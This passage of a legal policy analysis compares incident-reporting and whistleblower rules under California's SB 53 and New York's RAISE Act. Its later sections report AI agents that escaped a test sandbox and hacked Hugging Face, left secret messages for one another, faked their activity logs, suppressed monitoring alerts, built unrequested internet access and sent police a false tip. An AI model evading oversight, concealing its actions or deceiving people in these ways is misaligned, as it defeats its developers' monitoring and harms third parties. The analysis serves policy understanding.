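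Developers will need somewhere to send reports when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers will need the office's form for the disclosure statement before then. The act sets no date for any other rules. New York normally allows the public 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, so a rule first proposed in December 2026 would miss the start date unless the office used an emergency procedure. Developers would have to report even without a rule, because the act itself imposes the duty.

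### The quarterly summaries

Large frontier developers also send each office summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, every three months by default. An unreleased model can do damage outside the company. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion included an internal-only research prototype.

Under the July 2025 draft, developers would have published these assessments on their websites, with redactions where necessary. The committee's September synopsis lists the change to confidential summaries among the concessions to opponents. A fair security argument for the change is that a candid assessment might describe exactly how a model could get around its monitors. But outside researchers lost the chance to check a company's reasoning, and the state offices receive only a summary. Neither law specifies how long or detailed the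 summary must be, or lets the office require the full assessment.

The duty covers "any" assessment, so a developer that made none in a given quarter would have nothing to send. But it would have to address risk from internal use before long, because large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess that risk, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

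SB 53 requires Cal OES to restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. It doesn't require anyone to review them, gives no express power to share them, and leaves them out of the annual report. New York's office has somewhat more freedom.

| | Incident reports, California | Incident reports, New York | Internal-use summaries, California | Internal-use summaries, New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
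| Must the office review them? | Yes | Yes | No express duty | No express duty |
| Who may receive them from the office? | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Any governmental entity | No express power to share | Any governmental entity |
| Can the public request them? | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Do they feed into the annual report? | Yes, anonymized and aggregated | Yes, anonymized and aggregated | No | Only if the office considers them relevant |

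The last column includes "probably" because of a drafting error. New York's exemption from records requests covers assessments of internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. The drafters evidently meant to protect the summaries, and the act elsewhere requires a confidential way to submit them, so a court would probably apply the exemption despite the error.

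The summaries would be most useful when read alongside an incident report. If a developer's April summary rated the danger of a model evading oversight as low, and in June it reported that a model had been falsifying its activity logs, an official with both documents could ask what the April assessment had missed. Even with eight large developers, the default schedule would produce only 32 summaries a year, which one person could read.

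### Penalties

A large developer that fails to report an incident risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that failed to report three incidents could owe up to $3 million in California and $7 million in New York, and both states could pursue it over the same events. The same maximums apply to a missing summary and to a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. In both states the Attorney General has to sue, and the amount depends on how serious the violation was.

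Neither clause adds a daily fine for lateness. The maximum stays the same however late a large developer's report is, though a court would probably treat a longer delay as more serious. New York does fine companies $1,000 a day for failing to register, and the DFS office can impose that fine itself after a hearing. The fine would take 1,000 days to reach the maximum for one missed incident report.

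Smaller developers must report incidents but face no fine if they don't. This gap probably arose when legislators rewrote SB 53 in the summer of 2025. In July the bill had a single class of "large developer", and the committee proposed a revenue threshold for it to avoid overburdening start-ups. The September version split that class in two and required both to report, but applied the penalty only to the larger companies. New York then copied the arrangement.

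A small developer that hid an incident in California might still face penalties under the state's general unfair-competition law, which lets the Attorney General sue over business practices that break other statutes and seek up to $2,500 per violation. It is uncertain whether a court would apply that law here, and the penalty would do little to deter a company that can afford a frontier training run. The developer's main reasons to report would be to protect its reputation and to avoid having to explain its silence to a jury if someone were injured.

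### What Cal OES has received so far

SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to publish a running count, so the first official figure is due on 1 January 2027. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Mission Local reported. Her committee oversaw the bill, and Cal OES may send reports to the legislature, so the office had apparently not shared enough in eight months to answer the question.

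She also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the bill passed. If that was still true in 2026, the state would receive no reports even if every company complied. It would also receive none if no company complied, so legislators couldn't tell from a count of zero in January whether companies were following the law. There is some reason to doubt that they would. Shortly before the law took effect, Bommasani told CalMatters that only three of the 13 companies his group had recently studied regularly reported incidents.

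The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection returned to SB 53 on 27 October 2026 for a hearing listed as *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*. The next day, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) described legislators questioning AI executives and experts at a committee hearing.

The internal-use summaries are a better test of compliance, because developers have to send them even when nothing has gone wrong. A large developer on the default schedule should have sent Cal OES three of them by the end of September 2026. Cal OES could count the companies that had done so and compare that count with public estimates of how many are covered. Legislators would have to ask for the count, since the annual report covers only incidents.

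## Reports from employees and the public

State officials will learn about most incidents from the developer responsible, if it reports them. SB 53 also lets anyone report a critical safety incident to Cal OES. It protects some employees of frontier developers from retaliation if they take a concern to the Attorney General, federal officials or certain colleagues. It gives no such protection to people who report to Cal OES as members of the public.

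### The public route

Members of the public use the same online portal as developers, and the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services invites them to file confidentially. SB 53 requires the portal to collect the same four items from everyone, which suits developers better than the public. If an AI agent encrypted a hospital's records, the hospital's administrator could describe what happened and when, but she couldn't know whether the developer was using the model internally. She would also have to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which might be hard even for a specialist lawyer.

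SB 53 requires Cal OES to review every report from a developer, but the office "may review" those from the public. Officials can legally leave a public report unopened, and nobody has to acknowledge it or ask the developer for a response. This discretion makes some sense, because anyone can file online and a state form about dangerous AI will probably attract many complaints about ordinary chatbots. But the annual report on incidents covers only those that Cal OES has reviewed, so its statistics will leave out any public report that nobody reads.

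Public reports are most useful as a check on developers. If a hospital reports that a patient died and the developer reports nothing for weeks, Cal OES can ask the company about it or send the hospital's report to the Attorney General, who can sue. Once asked, the company would find it harder to claim later that it had never discovered the incident.

### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53 protects employees in a separate chapter that it added to the Labor Code. The chapter forbids every frontier developer, large or small, from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or using a policy or contract to prevent those disclosures. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

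*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, finds the definition of a covered employee unclear. Read broadly, it could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, since thefts of model weights can be critical safety incidents. Read narrowly, it could include only the safety team, or only the team members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. That seems right, because courts must construe SB 53 liberally, and "addressing" a risk is broader than "deciding about" one.

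Even the broad reading leaves out most engineers. Someone who makes training runs faster or builds the chat interface isn't responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, although she may be the first to notice one. The definition also leaves out board members, independent contractors and the outside evaluators whom developers hire to test their models. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed contractors to address opposition concerns. The removal matters because the industry often uses contractors for safety testing. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that he is an employee.

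The Labor Code governs only employment under California law, so a safety researcher in a developer's London office probably can't rely on it.

An employee may be able to tell from the company's notices whether she is covered. Developers must notify covered employees of their rights, either by displaying a notice in the workplace or by sending each of them a written notice every year and making sure they acknowledge it. A company that sends written notices has to identify each covered employee, and would find it awkward to argue in court later that a recipient wasn't covered.

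### What a covered employee may disclose

SB 53 protects employees who disclose that a developer has violated the act's rules, for example by failing to report an incident, misleading the public about catastrophic risk or ignoring its own published framework. It also protects employees who disclose that the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law.

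For either kind, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" what she discloses. She doesn't have to be right, and nobody has to have been hurt. But the danger must result from a catastrophic risk, so the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident also apply. LawAI worries that this will deter people from reporting, because almost nobody can calculate the toll of a new kind of accident in advance. An employee who expects 30 deaths, or hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, has no protection under this heading.

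Covered employees manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and one broken wrist can be enough for such an incident. Yet SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns her manager that an agent might break someone's wrist only if the company is also violating the act or the danger is catastrophic. Otherwise, she may have to rely on older laws, such as the Labor Code rule that protects complaints about unsafe working conditions.

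SB 53 also limits who may receive the disclosure. Outside the company, the employee can go to the Attorney General or a "federal authority". Inside it, she can tell anyone who has authority over her, or a fellow covered employee with the power to look into such problems, uncover them or fix them. Disclosures to journalists don't qualify, even when the danger is urgent. SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority". LawAI and Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, both doubt that the term clearly includes members of Congress. Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, adds that the text doesn't specify whether it means California's Attorney General or the federal one. That probably makes no difference, since the federal Attorney General is a federal authority anyway.

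### An employee who goes to Cal OES

SB 53's ban on retaliation doesn't cover employees' reports to Cal OES, even though that office receives incident reports from developers. An employee who files through its portal has to rely instead on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law.

Section 1102.5, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects employees who disclose information to "a government or law enforcement agency". Cal OES is a government agency, and SB 53 expressly preserves the section, including for employees who aren't covered employees. But the section protects employees only if they have good reason to think the information reveals a breach of a statute, rule or regulation, not merely a danger.

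| Who discloses | What | To the Attorney General | To Cal OES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | A violation of SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| Covered employee | A catastrophic danger, no violation | Protected by SB 53 | Not protected by either |
| Any other employee | A violation of SB 53 | Protected by section 1102.5 | Protected by section 1102.5 |
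| Any other employee | A catastrophic danger, no violation | Not protected by either | Not protected by either |
| Independent contractor or outside evaluator | Either | Not protected by either | Not protected by either |

Whether section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports an incident can depend on timing. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that a model has been deceiving it in a way that makes the incident reportable. An engineer who tells Cal OES on 4 March discloses no violation of the reporting rule, because the company has until 16 March to file. If she waits until 17 March and has good reason to think the company hasn't filed, section 1102.5 protects her, even if the company did file and never told her. LawAI points out that this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have made a report.

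Unlike SB 53's chapter, section 1102.5 also has an exception for an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. At an AI company, test results, training methods and security arrangements could all be trade secrets, so an employee who attached documents containing them to a Cal OES report would be taking a serious risk. A covered employee is safer sending the same material to the Attorney General, who may then pass it to Cal OES.

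The general law is broader than SB 53 in some respects. It covers "client employers", businesses that get workers through a labor contractor, so a tester supplied by a staffing agency may have a claim against the developer even though a self-employed consultant doesn't. It also bars employers from retaliating against an employee because a family member is a whistleblower. LawAI criticizes SB 53 for leaving out family members. That is fair for disclosures of danger, but section 1102.5 already covers family members when the disclosure is about a violation.

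### A wider definition, and a disclosure the company need not make

The Labor Code chapter defines "critical safety incident" more broadly than the definition for developers does. It covers any foundation model, with no compute threshold, and a theft of weights counts even if it results only in "damage to, or loss of, property".

The wider definition expands who is protected, but it doesn't directly expand what an employee may disclose, because the Labor Code chapter uses the term only to define a covered employee. An engineer whose whole job is to stop competitors from stealing a model is covered, even if the theft would never injure anyone. The chapter's definition of catastrophic risk expands what employees may disclose, because it also applies to any foundation model. If a frontier developer also has a smaller model, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that gives expert-level help with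 nerve agents, a covered employee may report that danger to the Attorney General. The company would never have to report an incident involving the smaller model.

The difference also matters for the largest models. Suppose a security engineer learns that hackers have copied the complete weights of her company's frontier model. Tests have shown that the model gives expert-level help with nerve agents once someone removes its safeguards. Her managers plan to close the security hole next quarter. The company doesn't have to report the theft because nobody has been hurt.

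If the engineer tells the Attorney General, SB 53 very probably protects her. Preventing theft is her job, so she is a covered employee. Catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's "storage" of a model. The test results and the open security hole give her reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial. Her case would be weaker if the company had already closed the hole, because it could argue that the remaining danger came from the thieves' activities rather than its own.

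If she sends the same facts to Cal OES, the state's emergency office, she has no protection unless they also show a violation. They might, because a large developer must follow its own published framework, which has to describe how it secures unreleased weights. If the framework promised to fix serious security holes within 30 days, leaving this one open until next quarter would break the law. If it promised nothing so specific, she would not be protected.

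### The hotline and the internal channel

Covered employees can call the Attorney General on a hotline that predates SB 53. The Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. During the initial review, officials must keep the information confidential, including the names of the caller and the employer. LawAI overlooks this rule when it says that the external channels have no confidentiality requirement, but the rule doesn't clearly protect callers after the initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

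Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report a danger or a violation anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. Because the employee may be anonymous, the company in practice needs something like a web page where the employee can log in with a case number to read the updates. When the company shares the disclosures with its officers and directors each quarter, it may leave out any officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

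An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI notes that an employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel as the law intends, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her. The law doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying to identify her, which may be easy if only a few dozen people have access to the information she reported. The law also requires a "reasonable" process but doesn't specify who should run it. LawAI fears that staff won't trust a channel run by the company's lawyers, who owe their duty to the company.

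### If the company retaliates

An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show that her disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. For example, a developer might dismiss a safety researcher two months after she called the hotline, citing a missed deadline. If an email shows that her manager was angry about the call, the company would need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her for the missed deadline alone, such as a record of dismissing others for similar delays. LawAI says that the same burden applies when any employee sues over a report of a violation.

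The employee can also ask a court to stop the retaliation before trial. She needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the court must consider whether refusing an order would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. An order stays in force while the company appeals. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

The financial remedies are less clear. The court may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins, but Luskin notes that SB 53 doesn't mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages. LawAI assumes that a successful employee would receive damages. Other law would probably provide many of the missing remedies, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place and, as Luskin says, California courts already let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy. Luskin also warns that SB 53 still permits agreements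 that send disputes to private arbitration. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025, would void such agreements.

California's fines are unlikely to deter retaliation. Section 1102.5 caps the penalty at $10,000 per violation, payable to the employee. That is 0.002 percent of the revenue of the smallest large developer. The penalty applies only to violations of that section, so it may not cover a company that punishes someone for disclosing a danger that breaks no law. SB 53's fine of up to $1 million doesn't cover retaliation.

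### The Attorney General's annual report

From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about covered employees' disclosures. The report must not compromise the employees' confidentiality, the developer's trade secrets or public safety. Legislators will be able to compare it with the annual report from Cal OES, and would have good reason to ask questions if, for example, the Attorney General reported six disclosures and Cal OES reported no incidents.

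The count will be incomplete, though, because it covers only disclosures that the Attorney General has reviewed, and SB 53 neither requires that review nor sets a deadline for it. The count also leaves out reports from employees who aren't covered and disclosures that were made only to federal authorities or within the company.

A disclosure may also result in no action. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger if no law has been broken, that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

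### The critics and the sponsors

LawAI's overall judgment is mixed, but it credits SB 53 with greatly increasing the number of safety problems that employees can report, mainly because the act created legal duties that a company can violate. The general California law covers only violations, and many of the dangers that worry safety staff break no law. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet had nevertheless argued that the new chapter was unnecessary. In a letter reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they said that existing law already covered AI safety and that rewriting it for one industry would cause confusion.

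The harshest criticism comes from *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press. Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited protection to employees in safety roles. Winshell compared the result with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard, and with California's health care law, which protects patients as well. The governor's expert group had recommended covering contractors. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, called the narrowing "concerning".

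Winshell is right about who lost protection but wrong about when it applies. His comparison table lists employees as unprotected before harm occurs, and the article treats three of the four critical safety incidents as limits on what they may disclose, but those incidents determine who is a covered employee. The disclosure rules cover dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone and violations that cause no harm. When a reporter asked Senator Wiener whether the law protects people who speak up before harm occurs, he answered, "I think it would be before or after," and the text supports him. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had also supported an early draft, said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires reasonable cause, not proof, but her complaint about the size of the threshold is still valid.

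Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower definition, telling the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against companies. The sponsors wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the laboratories' fears about trade secrets and about being "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers".

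The trade-secret part of that defense is weak. SB 53 protects disclosures only to officials and to people inside the company, and it keeps covered employees' reports out of public records. Covering contractors wouldn't have protected anyone who went to a newspaper. Gandhi has a better argument about unfair use, because the burden of proof makes it risky to dismiss anyone who has made a disclosure, and a poor performer could file one to protect their job. But a large developer can bear that risk, and the same rule already applies to employees throughout California who report violations of any law.

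Wiener called the protection for disclosures that involve no violation "a very bold new step". Winshell replied that other industries have had similar rules for years. In November 2025 Wiener said he had no plans to update the act.

### New York

The RAISE Act treats public reports the same way as SB 53. The DFS office must set up a way for anyone to report a critical safety incident, and under the New York State Senate's text it "may review" these reports. The office could use its rulemaking power to commit itself to reading them or replying to them.

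The RAISE Act has no clause about employees. It doesn't forbid retaliation, require an internal channel or provide for an annual report on employee disclosures, and it rules out private lawsuits over violations of its own provisions. But it preserves rights under existing law, which is broad in New York. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects employees who disclose a violation of law, or what they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The section has no 50-person threshold and no list of qualifying incidents. LawAI notes that it covers contractors, and reads it as covering significant harm to even a single person.

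Section 740 generally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before going to a public body such as the DFS office. It waives this requirement in some situations, including when there is an imminent and serious danger to the public or when the employee reasonably expects the company to destroy evidence. SB 53 lets a covered employee go straight to the Attorney General.

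Suppose a self-employed tester in New York concludes that a model about to go on sale could help someone poison 20 people. If he tells the company and it does nothing, he has a good claim to protection if he then reports his concern to the DFS office. The same tester in San Francisco would have no claim under SB 53 or section 1102.5, because he is a contractor, the danger is too small, and selling the model may break no law. Several of the leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are based in San Francisco, so New York's broader law protects fewer of the people most likely to see a problem.

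## Why California said the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident had its first public test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data sets. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

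### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks so that the measurement would be accurate, and had closed the test environment to the internet except for one internal service that fetched software. The agents got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to leave the test environment or attack another company.

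Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, describing more than 17,000 automated actions. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one.

In late August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where agents were leaving one another secret messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI limited the researchers to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. There may have been more concealment than they found.

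### Three categories that fail

Two of SB 53's four categories require a death or physical injury, and the intrusion caused neither. The weights category would therefore not apply even if the agents had copied OpenAI's models, which no public account suggests. The loss-of-control category does not apply only because of the injury requirement. The agents were out of control on any plausible meaning of the phrase, since they evaded the people overseeing them, no human was directing them, and OpenAI apparently didn't know where they were.

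The catastrophic-risk category is harder to apply, because it requires "harm" without saying how much. Hugging Face suffered some harm, since it had to find the intruders and repair the damage. The agents' behaviour also matches two of the three kinds of behaviour in the definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of the developer's control. On the strict reading, though, the damage had to exceed $1 billion, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited.

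On the broad reading, the potential loss matters more than the actual loss. Companies worldwide download models from Hugging Face, so an agent that tampered with popular files there could in theory have done damage in thousands of places at once. But the developer would have to report only if there was a foreseeable and material risk of a loss above $1 billion, and the agents' search for test answers is weak evidence of such a risk. California's Attorney General later called the attack "entirely foreseeable", but he was referring to the break-in, not to a loss of that size.

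### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

The remaining category, deception, is the only one that can apply without harm. Arnold and Llerena examined its conditions in July, before anyone had published the findings about secret messages and faked logs.

They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, because the agents got around its restrictions and then tried to pass its test with stolen information. But an agent can cheat openly, and nothing public in July showed whether these agents had tried to hide what they did.

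The August findings largely fill that gap. A faked log entry is a very clear case of concealment. The secret messages are weaker evidence, because agents could use an unauthorized message board just to share notes. OpenAI has described agents that "collaborate through unapproved channels" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026), but an unapproved channel isn't necessarily hidden.

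It is less certain that the agents faked the logs to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring, as the category requires. An agent might falsify a log only to make a stolen answer look honest, which would deceive whoever scores the test. But if OpenAI's staff used the same logs to monitor the agents, the fake entries also undermined that monitoring. A developer would have a hard time arguing that the law ignores this because it was only a side effect.

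Reporters and lawyers have disagreed about SB 53's exception for evaluations. The exception covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, so KQED went too far in reporting that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". OpenAI's test, which Arnold and Llerena link to a benchmark called ExploitGym, was designed to draw out hacking skills on assigned tasks in a closed environment. OpenAI could reply that running a hacking test with the filters off encourages agents to get past every barrier they meet, including OpenAI's own, but nothing in its public account suggests it was testing whether agents would falsify its records.

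The last condition, that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena thought an intrusion with no injuries and little financial damage fell far short of mass casualties or a $1 billion loss.

OpenAI's statements make this condition easier to meet. It called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents, without proper safeguards, are "now able to work around technical controls" and take dangerous actions that no human directed. Those abilities closely resemble two of the behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk. The word "now" also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that its estimate of the danger hadn't changed. OpenAI later paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

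The grammar of the clause helps the other side, because the deception itself has to demonstrate the increased risk, and the break-in at Hugging Face mostly demonstrated that the agents could hack. If the faked logs are the reason OpenAI failed to notice an attack lasting two and a half days, they showed that agents can hide an attack on someone else from their developer, which is alarming. But OpenAI may not have been looking. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it didn't monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The worse the monitoring was, the less deception the agents needed to go unnoticed, so the faked logs are weaker evidence of increased risk.

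The August findings therefore turn a weak case for reporting into a fairly even one. The other conditions are probably met, and a court could rule either way on catastrophic risk.

The faked logs may also have changed the deadline. If they made the intrusion a critical safety incident, the 15 days began when OpenAI discovered them. It did so by late August, so the report would have been due by mid-September. Snow could have been right on 10 August, given the facts then public, even if OpenAI later had to report the incident.

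### The state's explanation and the replies

Mission Local's report on the hearing doesn't include which condition Snow thought was missing. A Cal OES spokesperson later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but few of the law's critics have asked for it. Such incidents would include criminals stealing an AI company's payroll records, whereas in July the company's own models carried out the intrusion.

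Cal OES's opinion doesn't bind a court, and SB 53 gives the office no formal role in deciding what developers must report. But if the Attorney General ever sought a penalty for a missing report, OpenAI could point out that the office that receives the reports had publicly said none was due. Other developers will probably also conclude that they don't have to report similar incidents. Mission Local's article came out after the METR findings and mentions no change in the office's position.

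At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when the bill passed. If she meant that companies' models weren't yet dangerous enough, she was right about the categories that depend on catastrophic risk but wrong about loss of control, which has covered injuries as minor as a broken wrist since the law took effect. The Hugging Face intrusion fell outside that category because it injured no one, and the category still wouldn't have applied if more capable agents had emptied every server the company owns.

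In July, Senator Scott Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong and that he had worked hard to produce a bill the governor would sign. He sounded less satisfied by September, when he told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident and that the people who had dismissed his warnings as science fiction were wrong. These views are compatible, since SB 53 may have been the best law available even though it did not cover the incident.

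Nathan Calvin of Encode AI stressed that the attack "actually harmed a third party". He compared OpenAI with a lettuce supplier linked to a food poisoning outbreak, which had said it was withdrawing its lettuce while federal officials investigated. By his account, OpenAI was saying that the same thing might happen again and that it didn't know how to stop it. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI did tighten its safeguards and pause some training. But it does show what California lacked, since food regulators can investigate an outbreak before anyone has proved its source and Cal OES can't investigate even a reportable incident.

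Governor Newsom's office responded to critics by noting that he had signed SB 53. A spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, said the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". OpenAI asked for a broader law in August, which suggests that it also thought the existing law didn't cover the intrusion.

### The same incident under other texts

Readers can check Wiener's claim about SB 1047 against the bill's wording, along with the broader suspicion that lawmakers once had the right definition and gave it up.

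| Text | Best argument for a report | Main obstacle | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Unrequested behaviour and a failed control | The incident itself had to increase the risk of critical harm | Probably |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Deception of the developer | None that is serious | Almost certainly |
| SB 53 as signed | Deception of the developer | "Materially increased catastrophic risk" | Unclear, though Cal OES said no |
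| 2025 RAISE bill | Unrequested behaviour and a failed control | It had to be evidence of a higher risk of critical harm | Almost certainly |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Deception of the developer | The same as in SB 53 | Unclear |

The intrusion easily fits two of SB 1047's four kinds of incident, because the agents did something no user had requested and the test environment, a technical control, failed to contain them. It is harder to show that the intrusion met the bill's other condition, that an incident "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that it only revealed an existing risk, but the risk was higher during the two and a half days when hundreds of unsupervised agents were loose on the internet with stolen credentials. The bill didn't require the increase to be permanent.

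Wiener is probably right about the report, although the text doesn't support a claim as firm as "would have been covered." His stated reason was that SB 1047 had "multiple state pathways" to trigger it, which may refer to more than incident reports. An outside auditor under the bill might have asked why a test of hacking skills had any internet connection. The bill's shutdown requirement would have helped less, since OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which had already stopped it. Calvin made the more modest and more convincing argument that, with SB 1047 in place, the state could have begun setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to prevent this sort of incident.

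Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, the faked logs would have been enough to make the intrusion reportable, because the deception didn't have to show a materially increased risk. Legislators dropped that draft's wording only ten months before the intrusion.

The 2025 RAISE bill would have covered the incident most clearly, because it counted incidents that merely revealed a danger and had no exception for evaluations. Its definition of critical harm also depended partly on whether a model's conduct would be a crime if a human did it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that a foreign state that did what the agents did would likely have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Without the amendments, the bill would have been in force by July, and OpenAI would have had to report by July 24 at the latest.

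Under New York's RAISE Act, the reporting deadline starts running once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. A developer that found faked entries in its logs therefore couldn't delay reporting until it knew exactly why the agents made them. It could still argue, as in California, that the risk hadn't materially increased.

### Other incidents below the threshold

When KQED reported on the intrusion in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a containment failure. KQED noted that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI didn't mean they had had no incidents. Within days, Meta and Anthropic disclosed intrusions by their own models. According to The Next Web, none of these incidents triggered SB 53 either.

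Anthropic's three cases are further from being reportable than OpenAI's because its models were operating as if they were still in an exercise. A model in that position has no reason to hide anything from its developer, and Anthropic described no concealment. Nobody was hurt, and the cases don't meet the first condition of the deception category.

An earlier Anthropic case shows the limits of the evaluation exception. In April 2026 a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so and then, without being asked, built a route to the wider internet. The exception would cover any deception involved in the escape, because the exercise was designed to elicit the escape. It is less clear that the exercise was designed to elicit the wider internet access. But nothing in KQED's account suggests that the model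 deceived anyone, so the incident falls outside the category whether or not the exception applies.

Agents also got into systems where a breach could do serious damage without injuring anyone. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May. A lawsuit by four nonprofit groups, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), describes the Australian target as a healthcare database and also alleges an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. If an agent published the medical records of a million patients, the loss-of-control category wouldn't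 apply, because exposure of private information isn't bodily injury. The developer would have to report the incident only if the damage or the agent's deception put it in another category.

The same lawsuit cites press reports that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model misled the police, not Anthropic, so the deception category doesn't apply. But the tip might have become reportable if officers had acted on it and injured an innocent man during the arrest. A lawyer could then argue that loss of control of the model had caused bodily injury, and the company might have had 15 days to report it.

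In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). "Were able to" leaves open whether the agents had done this or only could have, and ability alone wouldn't count, because the category requires a model to use deceptive techniques. If agents did this in ordinary internal use, it is a better candidate for a report than the Hugging Face intrusion, because there was no evaluation to invoke as an exception and the target was clearly the developer's own monitoring. Disabling an alarm is also good evidence of concealment. Only catastrophic risk would remain in dispute. Reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

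### The Attorney General's suit

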